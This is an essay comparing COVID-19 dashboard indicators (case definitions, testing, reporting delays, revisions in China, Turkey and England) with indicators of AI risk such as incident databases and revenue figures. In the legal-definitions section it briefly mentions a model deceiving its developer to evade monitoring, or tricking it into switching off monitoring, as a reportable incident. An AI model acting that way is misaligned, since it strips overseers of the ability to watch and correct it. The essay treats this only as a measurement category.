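# What COVID-19 dashboards teach about choosing indicators of AI risk

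## How a dashboard produces a headline number

A public dashboard is a web page that shows a small set of regularly updated figures, usually as totals, charts and maps, so readers can take in a situation at a glance. *Reflections on the Use of Dashboards in the Covid-19 Pandemic* (Arleo, Borgo and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to a vehicle's instrument panel and notes that almost every country built its own dashboard during the pandemic.

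Each figure on a dashboard is an indicator, a number published regularly to stand for something that nobody can observe directly. Nobody could count coronavirus infections as they happened, so dashboards showed confirmed cases. An indicator becomes a headline indicator once the press, the public or rule-makers treat it as the summary of the whole situation, as they did with cases and deaths in 2020.

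Governments and companies now also use indicators to judge how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing and how dangerous it is. These include test scores, tallies of accidents and misuse, and estimates of computing power. The pandemic is a useful precedent because researchers have had years to work out how far off its indicators were and why.

### The main dashboards

On January 22, 2020, Lauren Gardner, an engineering professor at Johns Hopkins University, and her graduate students put a world map online with red dots for known cases. Their data came at first from a single Chinese website, according to *Recognizing the importance of COVID-19 data wrangling*. The students read news reports and typed the numbers into a Google spreadsheet. In *‘We Had to Get This Right’*, an oral history from the university's Applied Physics Laboratory, the lab's engineers describe joining within a week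 and writing programs to collect figures from websites and check them for anomalies. By March the dashboard was getting 60 million hits a day, and by July it covered more than 3,500 locations.

Much of this data was second-hand. For Germany, Johns Hopkins at first used online services that gathered numbers from sources such as local newspapers. The dashboard of the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, used only the official reporting system. *Web-Based COVID-19 Dashboards and Trackers in the United States* describes the Johns Hopkins team as an "aggregator of aggregators". One of the team's American sources was the COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort.

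The COVID Tracking Project began because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US national public health agency, had stopped publishing the number of tests. Shortly before midnight on March 4, 2020, two journalists at The Atlantic, Alexis Madrigal and Robinson Meyer, emailed every US state to ask how many people it had tested. About 150 Americans had been diagnosed by then, but without the number of tests, nobody could tell whether that count was low because the virus was rare or because few people had been tested. According to the Online Archive of California's *COVID Tracking Project records*, the two journalists joined forces with Jeff Hammerbacher, a data scientist who was collecting figures independently. More than 550 people eventually contributed to the project.

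In The Atlantic's *Why the Pandemic Experts Failed* (2021), the founders recall assuming that the government had the data and needed only a nudge to release it. When the CDC published its own dashboard in early May, they judged it deeply inadequate. The White House then reproduced one of the volunteers' charts. The project ended its daily updates in March 2021. By then, its founders thought the federal government could finally track the pandemic itself.

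Our World in Data, a small research publisher with eight staff at the start of 2020, filled other gaps. Mathieu, Dattani and Rodés-Guirao (2024), in *How our team at Our World in Data became a global data source*, recall that the World Health Organization (WHO) published its daily figures in a spreadsheet with frequent errors. Global totals did not match the sum of the country figures, and cumulative deaths sometimes fell from one day to the next. The team copied numbers from WHO reports by hand, then built a testing dataset that eventually covered more than 130 countries and territories. Some governments counted people tested and others counted swabs. These counts differ because many people take more than one test.

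Dashboards often disagreed because case counts reached them by so many different routes. *Consistency of Daily Number of Reported COVID-19 Cases in 191 Countries* (2025) compares the WHO's daily counts, which came mainly from governments, with those of Johns Hopkins from 2020 to 2022. On March 31, 2022, for example, Johns Hopkins showed 264 new cases in Afghanistan and the WHO showed 220. The average ratio between the two sources was within 10% of 1 in only 60 countries, and in 23 it was below 0.4 or above 1.6. There is no true count to compare them with, so we can't tell which source was closer.

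### What the dashboards showed

The broadest survey of these sites dates from July 2020. Ivanković, Barbazza and colleagues (2021), in *Features Constituting Actionable COVID-19 Dashboards*, looked for public web pages that reported key pandemic figures, updated them regularly and included a chart or map. They asked one another and several international networks of public health researchers for examples, followed up the leads, and found 265 candidates. After screening and review, they kept 158 dashboards from 53 countries. Seventeen researchers, who between them read more than 20 languages, divided the sites and completed a standard form for each, covering its main page and anything one click away. They also scored how well each site supported decisions.

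Public health and epidemiological indicators appeared on 155 of the 158 dashboards (98.1%). Confirmed cases (94.9%) and deaths (86.1%) were the only indicators on more than two thirds of them. Only 80 dashboards reported total tests, so at least 70 showed cases without the figure readers need to judge how extensively people had been tested.

Many dashboards did not explain their data. Thirty-nine (24.7%) named no data source. Only 31 (19.6%) explained both the quality of the data and its meaning, and 76 (48.1%) explained neither. The sample was not random, and about two thirds came from Europe, Central Asia and the Americas, so the percentages describe the dashboards that public health researchers knew about in the first months of the pandemic. The dashboards may well have improved later.

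It is harder to establish whether readers understood what they saw. *Design, Application, and Actionability of US Public Health Data Dashboards* (Stahlman, Yanovitzky and Kim, 2025) reviewed 89 published case studies of American dashboards on all health topics. Only 26 reported any assessment of usability. Fewer than half of the dashboards were still accessible or active when the review was done.

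### From an infection to a published case

Suppose a man in the United States catches the virus in April 2020. Whether he can be counted as a case depends first on the case definition, the written criteria for what counts. Some states counted only confirmed cases, while others also counted probable ones, as Erin Kissane, the COVID Tracking Project's managing editor, explained in 99% Invisible's *Pandemic Tracking and the Future of Data*. *Reliability of COVID-19 data* lists CDC criteria under which a person with symptoms and a link to a known case qualified as probable. If the man falls ill after his wife tests positive and never takes a test himself, he may be counted as a case in some states but not in others.

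Next, somebody has to detect and record the infection. The share of true events that are recorded is called the ascertainment rate. In the spring of 2020 it was very low, because tests were scarce and strict rules limited who could get one. The Atlantic puts the early American counts at perhaps a tenth, or even a twentieth, of the true number. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* reports that on April 18 the COVID Tracking Project had 721,245 confirmed cases and the CDC had 720,630. These totals differ by less than 0.1%, but both missed most infections. Close agreement between publishers is weak evidence of accuracy when they all depend on the same limited testing.

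If the man tests positive, someone has to read the result from a laboratory machine and type it into a computer. The result then passes through private computer systems before it reaches a government database. The reporting delay is the time between an event and its appearance in the published figures. For American deaths, the CDC estimated a median of about 20 days between the death and the report to state authorities. A quarter of deaths were reported in less than six days, and another quarter took more than 45.

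Daily figures also depend on when data are reported and collected. In the COVID Tracking Project's data, a date generally means the day its volunteers collected the figure. Reporting slowed at weekends and caught up afterwards, and occasionally a laboratory or county released a large backlog all at once. *Lessons Learned from CDC’s Global COVID-19 Early Warning and Response Surveillance System* reports that the CDC's global system closed its daily count at 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time and the WHO at 5 a.m., so two totals for the same date could cover different hours.

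A simple formula describes the whole chain. Let C(t) be the total number of cases published by day t. Then

C(t) = Σ N(s) × d(s) × a(s) × r(t − s), summed over every day s up to t.

Here N(s) is the number of true infections on day s, and d(s) is the share of them that meets the case definition. The ascertainment rate, a(s), is the share of those infections that somebody detects. Finally, r(t − s) is the share of detected cases that reaches the published figures within t − s days. It starts near zero and rises towards one as reports come in. For American deaths, the CDC's estimates imply that r was about 0.25 after six days, 0.5 after 20 days and 0.75 after 45.

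Suppose 1,000 people catch the virus on one day, 80% of them meet the case definition, testing detects 10% of those, and half of the detected cases reach the dashboard within a week. After a week, the dashboard has gained 40 cases from that day. If testing detects 20% instead, it gains 80. If instead the definition widens to cover all 1,000 infections, it gains 50, and if instead every report arrives within the week, it gains 80. The epidemic is the same each time. The reverse is more worrying, because if infections double while the ascertainment rate halves, the dashboard still gains 40 cases and the line on the chart stays flat.

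Measurement drift is a change in what an indicator measures while its name stays the same, and it is easy to mistake for a real change in the world. On March 1, 2021, Rochelle Walensky, the new director of the CDC, warned that cases and deaths were rising and cautioned the public about new variants. The founders of the COVID Tracking Project thought deaths could not be rising, because deaths follow cases by about a month and cases had been falling steeply a month earlier. States were working through backlogs of death certificates, and a winter storm in Texas and neighbouring states had delayed reports that then arrived together, so r in the formula had changed but N had not.

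The daily figure that most people watched is one day's total minus the previous day's, C(t) − C(t − 1), which makes it more easily distorted than the total itself. A German health official told Arleo and colleagues that a country once changed its criteria for a COVID-19 death, which produced a day with "minus deaths". The official spent that day answering calls from people asking whether the dead were coming back to life.

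This simplified formula leaves out false positives and people counted twice, both of which add cases without adding infections. It also treats definition and detection as separate steps, although the two are linked when the definition requires a laboratory test.

### Four families of AI indicators

Capability scores measure what AI models can do. They are usually results on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and independent research groups such as Epoch AI and METR publish their own.

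Incident counts tally events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The best-known sources are the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both draw on news reports. *How is AI harming us?*, from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, sorts 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, risk and severity.

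The rate of bad behaviour in tests is the share of trials in which a model does something its developers do not want, such as deceiving a user or helping with a harmful request. Developers include these rates in their safety reports for new models, and outside testers and government institutes publish others. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) turns benchmark results of this kind into a public dashboard organised by the risk categories in European AI rules. The paper's stated limitations include that benchmarks cover some risks better than others and that experts may disagree about which benchmark belongs to which risk.

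Physical and economic measures track AI's inputs, such as chips and electricity, and its commercial results, such as revenue and the share of firms that use it. Companies disclose some of these figures in their accounts. National statistical offices, the International Energy Agency and Epoch AI survey or estimate others.

The same reporting chain applies to AI incident counts with little change. A harm is counted only if it fits a database's criteria, a journalist notices it, and an editor eventually enters it. The one addition is exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm, because the true number of incidents can rise simply when more people use AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and borrows from epidemiology to separate exposure from the harm done per use.

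For the other three families, the parallel is looser and is an inference. A benchmark has no undetected answers, but it is uncertain how well its tasks represent the ability or danger that the score stands for.

Very little published work compares the two fields directly. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) uses the discipline's name, but proposes a standard way to record AI outputs and experts' responses to them. Abraham, Chen and colleagues come closest in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). They point out that governments in the pandemic had to act on incomplete counts, and did so by judging which phase an outbreak had reached. They propose similar judgements for AI harms, but their comparison covers only incident counts.

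## Changing what counts as a case

The case definition is the easiest term to change in the formula for published cases, because officials only have to rewrite a few lines of guidance. Health authorities changed it throughout the pandemic, often for good reasons.

Countries also started with different rules for counting cases. *Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries* (Suthar, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) compared the 25 countries with the most reported cases and found that 92% departed in some way from the WHO's definitions. The WHO had told countries from the start that they might need to adapt its definitions.

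### China's seven definitions

Between January 15 and March 3, 2020, China's National Health Commission issued seven versions of its case definition. Under the first, to count as a case, a patient needed a link to Wuhan or one of its wet markets, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia (including the failure of antibiotics), and a full genome sequence closely matching the new virus.

Version 2, three days later, dropped the antibiotics requirement and accepted a PCR test, which looks for the virus's genetic material, in place of full sequencing. Version 3 changed only the grading of severe cases. Version 4, on January 27, accepted links to other affected areas and required two of three types of clinical sign instead of all three. Version 5, on February 4, broadened the definition most. Doctors in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, could count a patient on symptoms and a chest scan alone, because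 laboratories could not test everyone. The commission dropped that category two weeks later, once it judged there were enough tests.

Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, estimated what the curve would have looked like under a single definition. They fitted a model to confirmed cases up to February 20, arranged by the date symptoms began. The model assumed that infections grew exponentially until the lockdowns of January 23 and then changed at a different rate. Growth rates could differ between Wuhan, the rest of Hubei and the rest of China, but each new definition multiplied the share of infections that doctors counted by a factor that was the same across the country. Because patients who fell ill just before a change might be diagnosed under the new definition, the model allowed each change to affect cases whose symptoms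 began up to ten days earlier.

The estimated share of infections counted rose 7.1 times from version 1 to version 2 of the case definition, with a 95% credible interval (the range that very probably holds the true value, if the model is right) of 4.8 to 10.9. It rose another 2.8 times (1.9 to 4.2) from version 2 to version 4, and 4.2 times (2.6 to 7.3) from version 4 to version 5. Together, these estimates imply that an infection was more than 80 times as likely to be counted under version 5 as under version 1. If version 5 had applied throughout and enough tests had been available, China would have had about 232,000 confirmed cases by February 20 (161,000 to 359,000), rather than the 55,508 it reported.

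The effect on the trend is less obvious than the effect on the total. If infections grow at a rate g per day, and the share counted rises by a factor k over T days, the published curve grows at

g + ln(k) / T.

Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.08 a day, and the case definition gradually widens over 20 days to include four times as large a share of them. The second term is then ln(4)/20, or about 0.07, and the published curve grows at 0.15 a day. Cases seem to double every 4.6 days, although infections double every 8.7 days.

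Something very close to this happened in Wuhan. Tsang and colleagues estimated that the growth rate there before January 23 was 0.15 a day without adjusting for changes in the case definition and 0.08 with the adjustment, which lengthened the estimated doubling time from 4.5 days to 8.7. Across the three regions, the unadjusted rates implied that each infected person initially infected 2.8 to 3.5 others, compared with 1.8 to 2.0 after adjustment. Anyone planning hospital beds from the unadjusted curve would have thought the virus was spreading much faster than it was.

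The model attributes any jump in detection around those dates to the definitions, but laboratories were also gaining capacity in the same weeks, and the two effects are hard to separate. The estimates also depend on the backfill assumption. When the team let each change reach back 15 days, the estimate rose from 232,000 to 253,000, with an interval from 158,000 to 436,000. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Suthar and colleagues note that a single change on February 12, which included clinically diagnosed mild cases, added more than 15,000 cases to the count.

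The commission had good reason to revise its criteria. Doctors were learning that the illness was often mild and had spread well beyond Wuhan, so the early criteria missed real cases. But the commission did not originally release the first two versions to the public, so outsiders could not have corrected at the time for the change between them, which had the largest estimated effect of any revision.

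### Turkey's patients and cases

On July 29, 2020, Turkey's health ministry replaced the word "cases" with "patients" in its daily table, as Daily Sabah (2020) later reported. "Patients" meant only people with symptoms, so the figures no longer included people who tested positive but felt well. The Turkish Ministry of Health's *Current Status in Turkey* (2020) for July 31 shows 982 new patients and 230,873 in total, with no note about the change.

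The health minister, Fahrettin Koca, acknowledged this on September 30, adding that people without symptoms made up "the vast majority" of cases. According to Al-Monitor's *Turkish Health Ministry admits to posting partial COVID-19 data*, an opposition lawmaker, Murat Emir, had just shared a document said to come from the ministry's laboratory system. It listed 29,377 new cases for September 10, a day for which the ministry had reported 1,512. Koca rejected the claim that the true caseload was 19 times the official one and insisted that everything in the ministry's table was correct. This was true in a narrow sense, because the table's figures were labelled "patients".

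The WHO counts anyone with a positive laboratory test as a confirmed case, with or without symptoms. Associated Press (2020) reported in early October that the WHO's Turkish office was again asking the government to follow that guidance. Suthar and colleagues found that Mexico and Saudi Arabia, like Turkey, counted people as confirmed cases only if they tested positive and also met the criteria for a suspected case.

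On November 25, Koca unexpectedly went back to announcing every positive test. Erkoyun and Kucukgocmen of Reuters reported 28,351 new infections that day, of which 6,814 had symptoms. The previous record, set a day earlier, was 7,381, counting only people with symptoms. The daily figure almost quadrupled overnight, even though the number of new cases with symptoms fell by 8%.

Even experienced reporters confused symptomatic patients with confirmed infections. On the same day, Reuters gave 467,730 as the total number of symptomatic patients so far, while Associated Press (2020) gave it as the total number of confirmed infections.

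The ministry did not correct the cumulative total for another two weeks. On December 10 the total rose from 955,956 to 1,748,567, according to AFP's *Turkey adjusts coronavirus cases up to 1.75 million* (2020). Bianet put the number of symptomatic patients that day at 564,435, so the 955,956 cannot have been a count of patients, although AFP described it as one. It was probably the number of patients reported up to November 24 plus all positive tests after that, since 460,916 patients plus 16 days of roughly 31,000 positive tests a day comes to about 957,000. The WHO's *COVID-19 Weekly Epidemiological Update* (2020) still listed 995,471 Turkish cases on December 13.

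The correction seems to have changed the total but not the daily counts. A later history of the epidemic in Turkey, *Genomic surveillance during the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic*, shows low case numbers until the last week of November 2020 and attributes them to counting only symptomatic cases. The curve therefore doesn't show the true course of the epidemic that autumn.

The final figures do not support the most dramatic accusation, that there were 19 infections for every patient. By December there were about three recorded infections for every patient, and on November 25 there were about four. But the ministry was later able to produce a full count for the whole period, which shows that it had kept one all along. This is the strongest evidence that the ministry chose to give the public the smaller number.

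### The British 28-day limit

Until August 2020, England's count of COVID-19 deaths included everyone who had died after testing positive, whatever the cause and however long after the test. Public Health England had adopted this rule in April to avoid undercounting. The rule was quick to apply because it required no judgement about the cause of death.

Loke and Heneghan (2020), in *Why no-one can ever recover from COVID-19 in England*, pointed out the flaw in July. A patient who left hospital in good health and was killed by a bus three months later would still be counted as a COVID-19 death. The error also grew as the epidemic shrank. Suppose 200,000 people have survived the infection and 3% of them die of other causes each year, since many are old. The rule would then yield about 16 COVID-19 deaths a day even with no virus in circulation. Scotland counted only deaths within 28 days of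 a positive test, so its figures fell much faster than England's that summer.

On August 12, all four UK nations adopted the 28-day limit for their daily figure. *UK slashes official virus death toll by more than 5,000* (Lawless, 2020) gives the UK total as 46,706 before the change and 41,329 after it. All of the difference came from England, where the total fell 13%, from 42,072 to 36,695, according to *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths* (Heneghan and Oke, 2020). Recent figures fell by a far larger percentage. England's deaths for July went from 2,086 to 574, and the 100 deaths announced on August 11 would have been 11 under the new limit.

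The agency explained its reasons in *Behind the headlines* (2020), a post now on the website of its successor, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). Staff found that, of all 41,598 deaths reported among confirmed cases up to August 3, 88% came within 28 days of the test, and 96% either came within 60 days or had COVID-19 on the death certificate. The agency therefore set up a second series, which counted deaths within 60 days plus any later death whose certificate mentioned the disease. This broader series would have reduced England's total by only 1,668.

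The case against the 28-day limit is that it excluded real COVID-19 deaths along with the false ones. Of 4,219 deaths it excluded, 2,295 (54%) had the disease on the death certificate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to updated PHE measures to record COVID-19 deaths*, the statistician Sheila Bird broke these down by time since the test. COVID-19 was on the certificate for 73% of deaths at 29 to 42 days, 48% at 43 to 60 days and around 30% after that. The share declines steadily, so day 28 is not a natural boundary. Bird wanted three tiers of deaths instead of a single cut-off.

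Paul Hunter, a professor of medicine, objected that the old total was already too low. Up to July 31, doctors in England and Wales had put COVID-19 on 51,210 death certificates, while the new rule gave 41,189 deaths for the whole UK. Keith Neal, an epidemiologist, agreed that some patients die after more than 28 days in intensive care, but thought the old measure had become "essentially useless for epidemiological monitoring". David Spiegelhalter, who works on communicating statistics, called the limit an improvement but still preferred death certificates, and said no count was truly correct.

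These positions conflict less than they seem to. The 28-day limit made the total less accurate but made the daily figure a much better guide to the trend, which was what people mainly used it for. Death certificates were more accurate but took about 11 days to arrive, compared with two or three for the 28-day count. *Comparison of two COVID-19 mortality measures used during the pandemic response* (Seghezzo et al., 2024) later found that 70% of the deaths within the limit came in the first 14 days, which is consistent with the count measuring acute illness. Because that percentage covers only deaths within the limit, it cannot show how many later deaths the limit missed.

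A count can change in meaning under a fixed definition if the thing it measures changes, as happened with the 28-day count. In 2020 and 2021, between 80% and 90% of deaths within 28 days of a positive test also had COVID-19 on the death certificate. By the summer of 2022 the share was below half, according to UKHSA's *Changes to the way we report on COVID-19 deaths* (2023). The Omicron variant was infecting huge numbers of people whom vaccines or earlier infections had protected from severe illness, so many of those who died soon after a positive test died of something else. In January 2023, death certificates replaced the 28-day count as the source of the headline figure.

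### Telling a correction from concealment

The Turkish and British revisions both lowered an embarrassing number, so we can infer little about the motive for a change from its direction. The two governments differed in what they told the public and when.

Britain paused its daily death figures during the review and published an explanation when it resumed them. The UK government's *New UK-wide methodology agreed to record COVID-19 deaths* names the critics who had raised the problem and says that independent academics had reviewed the method, which followed the statistics regulator's advice. The agency also published the 54% figure, the finding most damaging to its own choice. Turkey changed a word in a table and explained it two months later, under pressure. According to Duvar English's *WHO says it didn't know about Turkey's COVID-19 data*, the head of the WHO's Turkish office said the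 organisation had not known about the data.

Honest revisions were easier to follow when agencies kept a dated record of every version. A technical summary from UKHSA (2022) lists when daily reporting of deaths began, when the counting rule changed in August 2020 and when deaths after reinfection were added, so a reader can match each part of the chart to its rule. The WHO kept a public log of major changes and errata, and left its old reports unedited.

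Another was to run the old and new series side by side. Britain showed the death-certificate count alongside the 28-day count, and kept publishing the 28-day count for about five months after demoting it. From late November 2020, Turkey published its counts of patients and cases together, so readers can calculate the ratio between them.

The most laborious way to handle a new case definition was to recalculate past counts. Until 2022, England counted each person as a case only once, even if they were reinfected. That mattered little while reinfections were rare, but the Omicron variant made them common. UKHSA's *Changing the COVID-19 Case Definition* (2022) describes a new rule that generally treats positive tests 90 days apart as separate episodes. In a single day, staff regrouped all 19,833,233 positive results since the start of the pandemic into 15,177,316 episodes. This added 588,114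 cases, or about 4%, each counted on the date it occurred. If the agency had applied the rule only to new results, daily cases would have jumped by around a tenth, because reinfections by then made up about 10% of new episodes.

Recalculation works only if somebody has kept the individual records. England had every test result, so it could recalculate, but China could not have gone back and sequenced samples that nobody took in early January.

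### What counts as an AI incident

AI incidents have no agreed case definition either. The OECD's definition covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly have led to such harm but did not.

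The European Union's AI Act uses the narrower term "serious incident". It covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or emergency services, must report these incidents, as must developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

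California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers only a handful of developers. Its "critical safety incidents" include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Injuries or deaths also count if they result from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control over the model. So does a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, has a similar scope. Mengesha and colleagues describe both laws as limited to catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control.

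Suppose all these rules are in force, and an ambulance service uses an AI system, built on a leading company's model, to rank emergency calls. The system ranks a man's heart attack as minor. The ambulance comes an hour late, and the man survives with permanent heart damage. In a second version, a dispatcher spots the mistake and sends the ambulance at once.

| Definition | The man is injured | The dispatcher corrects the ranking | Must authorities publish the reports? |
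|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident | Hazard | Not a reporting law; its monitor uses public news reports |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Does not count | No |
| California SB 53 | Does not count | Does not count | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Does not count | Does not count | No |

Two of the four counts include the injury, but none of the three legal counts includes the near miss. The California list is stricter than the European one in some respects but broader in others. If a model tricked its developer into switching off monitoring and nobody was harmed, California might count the incident, while the EU would not.

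The legal counts are also mostly hidden. Mengesha and colleagues note that European reports go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them, and that neither state law requires public disclosure. California's emergency services office must produce an anonymised yearly summary from 2027, which would give a total but not the individual cases. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports. Without daily figures and case descriptions, an outsider could not do for these counts what Tsang and colleagues did for China's.

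Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts standardise what they count by writing down a question with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event to count, and over what period. Their own trial shows how much the result depends on which event is counted. They asked in how many conversations AI systems had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users seeking support. An automated search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But three of the 2025 entries described many people at once, so the estimated number of harms for that year ranged from 10,014 to 110,025. The increase from 2024 to 2025 was therefore sixfold when counted by entry but at least 5,000-fold when counted by conversation. Another three of the 2025 entries described safety tests that had drawn out the bad responses,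 and it is debatable whether those belong in a count of harm.

### Survey questions and revenue

Surveys and company accounts can shift in the same way. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI. It originally asked about use in producing goods or services, so an accountancy firm that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no. In late 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the same firm should now answer yes. The published share of firms using AI rose from about one in ten to more than one in six.

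The new question is probably better, since much office use of AI has nothing to do with producing the firm's goods or services. But a chart that joins the two versions shows several years' growth within weeks. To measure the effect of the new wording, the bureau would need to ask comparable groups of firms both questions at the same time, much as Britain published two death counts together. It cannot recalculate its earlier figures, because nobody asked firms the broader question in 2023.

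Revenue has a case definition too. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to an AI model, and the cloud company keeps $30. The model's developer can report $100 or $70 in sales, depending on whether it counts the cloud company's share. In September 2026, many news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning its recent sales scaled up to a full year, had reached $70 billion. Axios reported in October that the figure comparable with earlier ones was about $20 billion lower. Its sources said the $70 billion included an upward adjustment to count sales through partners in full, as OpenAI's rival Anthropic does.

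Both numbers can be accurate. The $70 billion is suited to comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, and the $50 billion to comparing OpenAI with its own past. Anyone who compared the $70 billion with an earlier figure calculated on the narrower basis would have overstated revenue by 40% and mistaken the difference for growth.

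## Counts that rise because more people look

Expanded testing can also raise a case count, even if the definition of a case stays the same. Suppose 10,000 people catch the virus every week and testing finds 10% of them, so the dashboard shows 1,000 new cases a week. Over the next ten weeks the government opens more test centres, and the share found rises to 25%. The dashboard now shows 2,500 new cases a week, which is growth of almost 10% a week with no rise in infections.

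### Test positivity as a partial correction

The usual check is test positivity, the share of tests that come back positive. If the first 1,000 cases came from 10,000 tests and the later 2,500 came from 50,000, positivity fell from 10% to 5%. When cases rise and positivity falls, better detection may explain the rise, as *Testing for COVID-19 cases in ASEAN* points out. But positivity doesn't reliably track infections either, since here it halved while infections stayed the same.

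When tests are scarce, doctors save them for patients who are probably infected. As supplies grow, people with mild symptoms or none get tested too, and a smaller share of them test positive. *Confidence in the dynamic spread of epidemics under biased sampling conditions* reports that in most US states, positivity tended to be lower when the number of tests was higher, and suggests changing test policies as one reason. High positivity can therefore mean many infections or too few tests, as *A novel benchmark for COVID-19 pandemic testing effectiveness* notes.

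*Better public decisions on COVID-19* divides people who test positive into those who got tested because they feared they were infected and those who had to prove they were not. Suppose 20,000 of the 50,000 weekly tests go to people with symptoms, and 2,300 are positive. The other 30,000 go to people who need a negative result to travel or work, and 200 are positive. If the government drops the travel and work rules, those 30,000 tests stop. Infections stay at 10,000 a week and cases fall slightly, from 2,500 to 2,300, but positivity rises from 5% to 11.5%.

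American positivity rose gradually from mid-March 2020, and positivity data alone could not show why. *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices* offers two explanations. States may have been detecting a growing share of infections, in which case estimates of how fast the virus was spreading were probably too high. Or they may have been running out of tests and reserving them for the people most likely to be infected.

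Positivity is more useful when combined with the case count. Cases per head underestimate the share of people who are infected, because many infected people never take a test. Positivity overestimates it, because people who take tests are more likely than others to be infected. *Using test positivity and reported case rates to estimate state-level COVID-19 prevalence* combines the two in a model and estimates that 1.43% of Americans were infected at the end of 2020, more than half of them undiagnosed. A simpler version, based on the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product), gives 1.54%.

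### From scarce tests to home tests

The share of infections detected in the United States roughly doubled during 2020. *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020 for US states* estimates that the median state detected 13.2% of its infections from March to May, with a range of 3.2% to 39.7% across states. Detection dipped in July and August, and from September to December the national average varied between 24% and 35%. At 13.2% detection, 1,000 reported cases correspond to about 7,600 infections, and at 30%, to about 3,300. Anyone who compared the heights of the spring and autumn waves on a dashboard would have badly underestimated the spring wave.

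The exact levels are uncertain because they depend on the assumed share of infected people who die. This model estimates that 22.4% of all infections in 2020 were reported, while the model that combines positivity with case rates estimates about a third.

Comparisons between countries were much worse. *Global SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence from January 2020 to April 2022* found that antibody surveys implied 51.3 infections for every reported case in the typical national study in the third quarter of 2020, and 10.5 a year later. But in the African countries with suitable studies, the ratio rose from 82.2 to 176.7 over the same year. By then it was 1.8 in high-income countries of the Americas, so the same number of reported cases implied nearly 100 times as many infections in those African countries.

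In 2022, detection of infections in the United States got worse again. From January, the federal government handed out huge numbers of home tests, with no central system for collecting the results. Santillana, Uslu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Tracking COVID-19 Infections Using Survey Data on Rapid At-Home Tests*, with an online survey that ran in 17 rounds from June 2020 to January 2023. They asked 306,799 adults whether they had tested positive and, if so, in which month they had felt ill. They compared the share of respondents reporting an infection each month with the figures on the Johns Hopkins dashboard.

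Until January 2022, the survey and the dashboard moved almost in step, with a correlation of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match). From February it fell to 0.55. Data on the amount of virus in sewage, which does not depend on anyone taking a test, shows that the dashboard no longer followed the trend in infections. Its correlation with the sewage data dropped from 0.79 to 0.31, while the survey's barely moved, from 0.92 to 0.89. The dashboard's count was also too low. It showed 25 million confirmed infections between February 2022 and January 2023, while the survey implied 79 million (with a 95% confidence interval of 71 to 86 million).

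New York City provides an even more extreme example. In *The prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 infection and other public health outcomes*, Qasmieh, Robertson and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,030 adults in May 2022 about the previous 14 days. They estimated that 1.5 million adults had been infected, almost 30 times the official count of 51,218. *“Boosting” Surveillance for a More Impactful Public Health Response* reports a similar survey for January to mid-March, which gave 1.8 million infections against 552,084 cases, a ratio of only about three.

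The ratio of 30 is probably too high. Half of the people counted as infected in the May survey said they had tested positive with a doctor or testing site, which implies about 770,000 people, 15 times the official count. Home tests cannot explain that gap. Either the city lost most of its official results, or some respondents reported an earlier illness or were more likely to answer the survey because they had been ill. Santillana and colleagues estimated only 1.2 million test-confirmed infections for all of New York State over two months. Even so, the official count clearly missed far more infections than it had in the winter.

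Positivity was more reliable than the case count. *Unreported SARS-CoV-2 Home Testing and Test Positivity* followed a group of Americans who reported their tests, and by the summer of 2022 more than 80% of those tests were done at home. Positivity among the home tests stayed close to the official figure, though the two were starting to diverge. A wider gap had appeared at the height of the winter wave. *Comparison of COVID-19 home-testers vs. laboratory-testers in New York State* cites a study that found positivity of 17.3% for home tests and 29.1% for laboratory tests in the first full week of January.

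### What goes into a count of AI incidents

Like case counts, AI incident databases depend on people looking. Mengesha and colleagues describe how the two best-known databases collect their entries. Volunteers send the AI Incident Database news articles and other documents, which human editors review. When the paper was written, the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read.

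The OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It takes clusters of related articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them. Articles about one event that appear more than four days apart may become separate entries, so a court case that stays in the news for months can add several incidents to the count.

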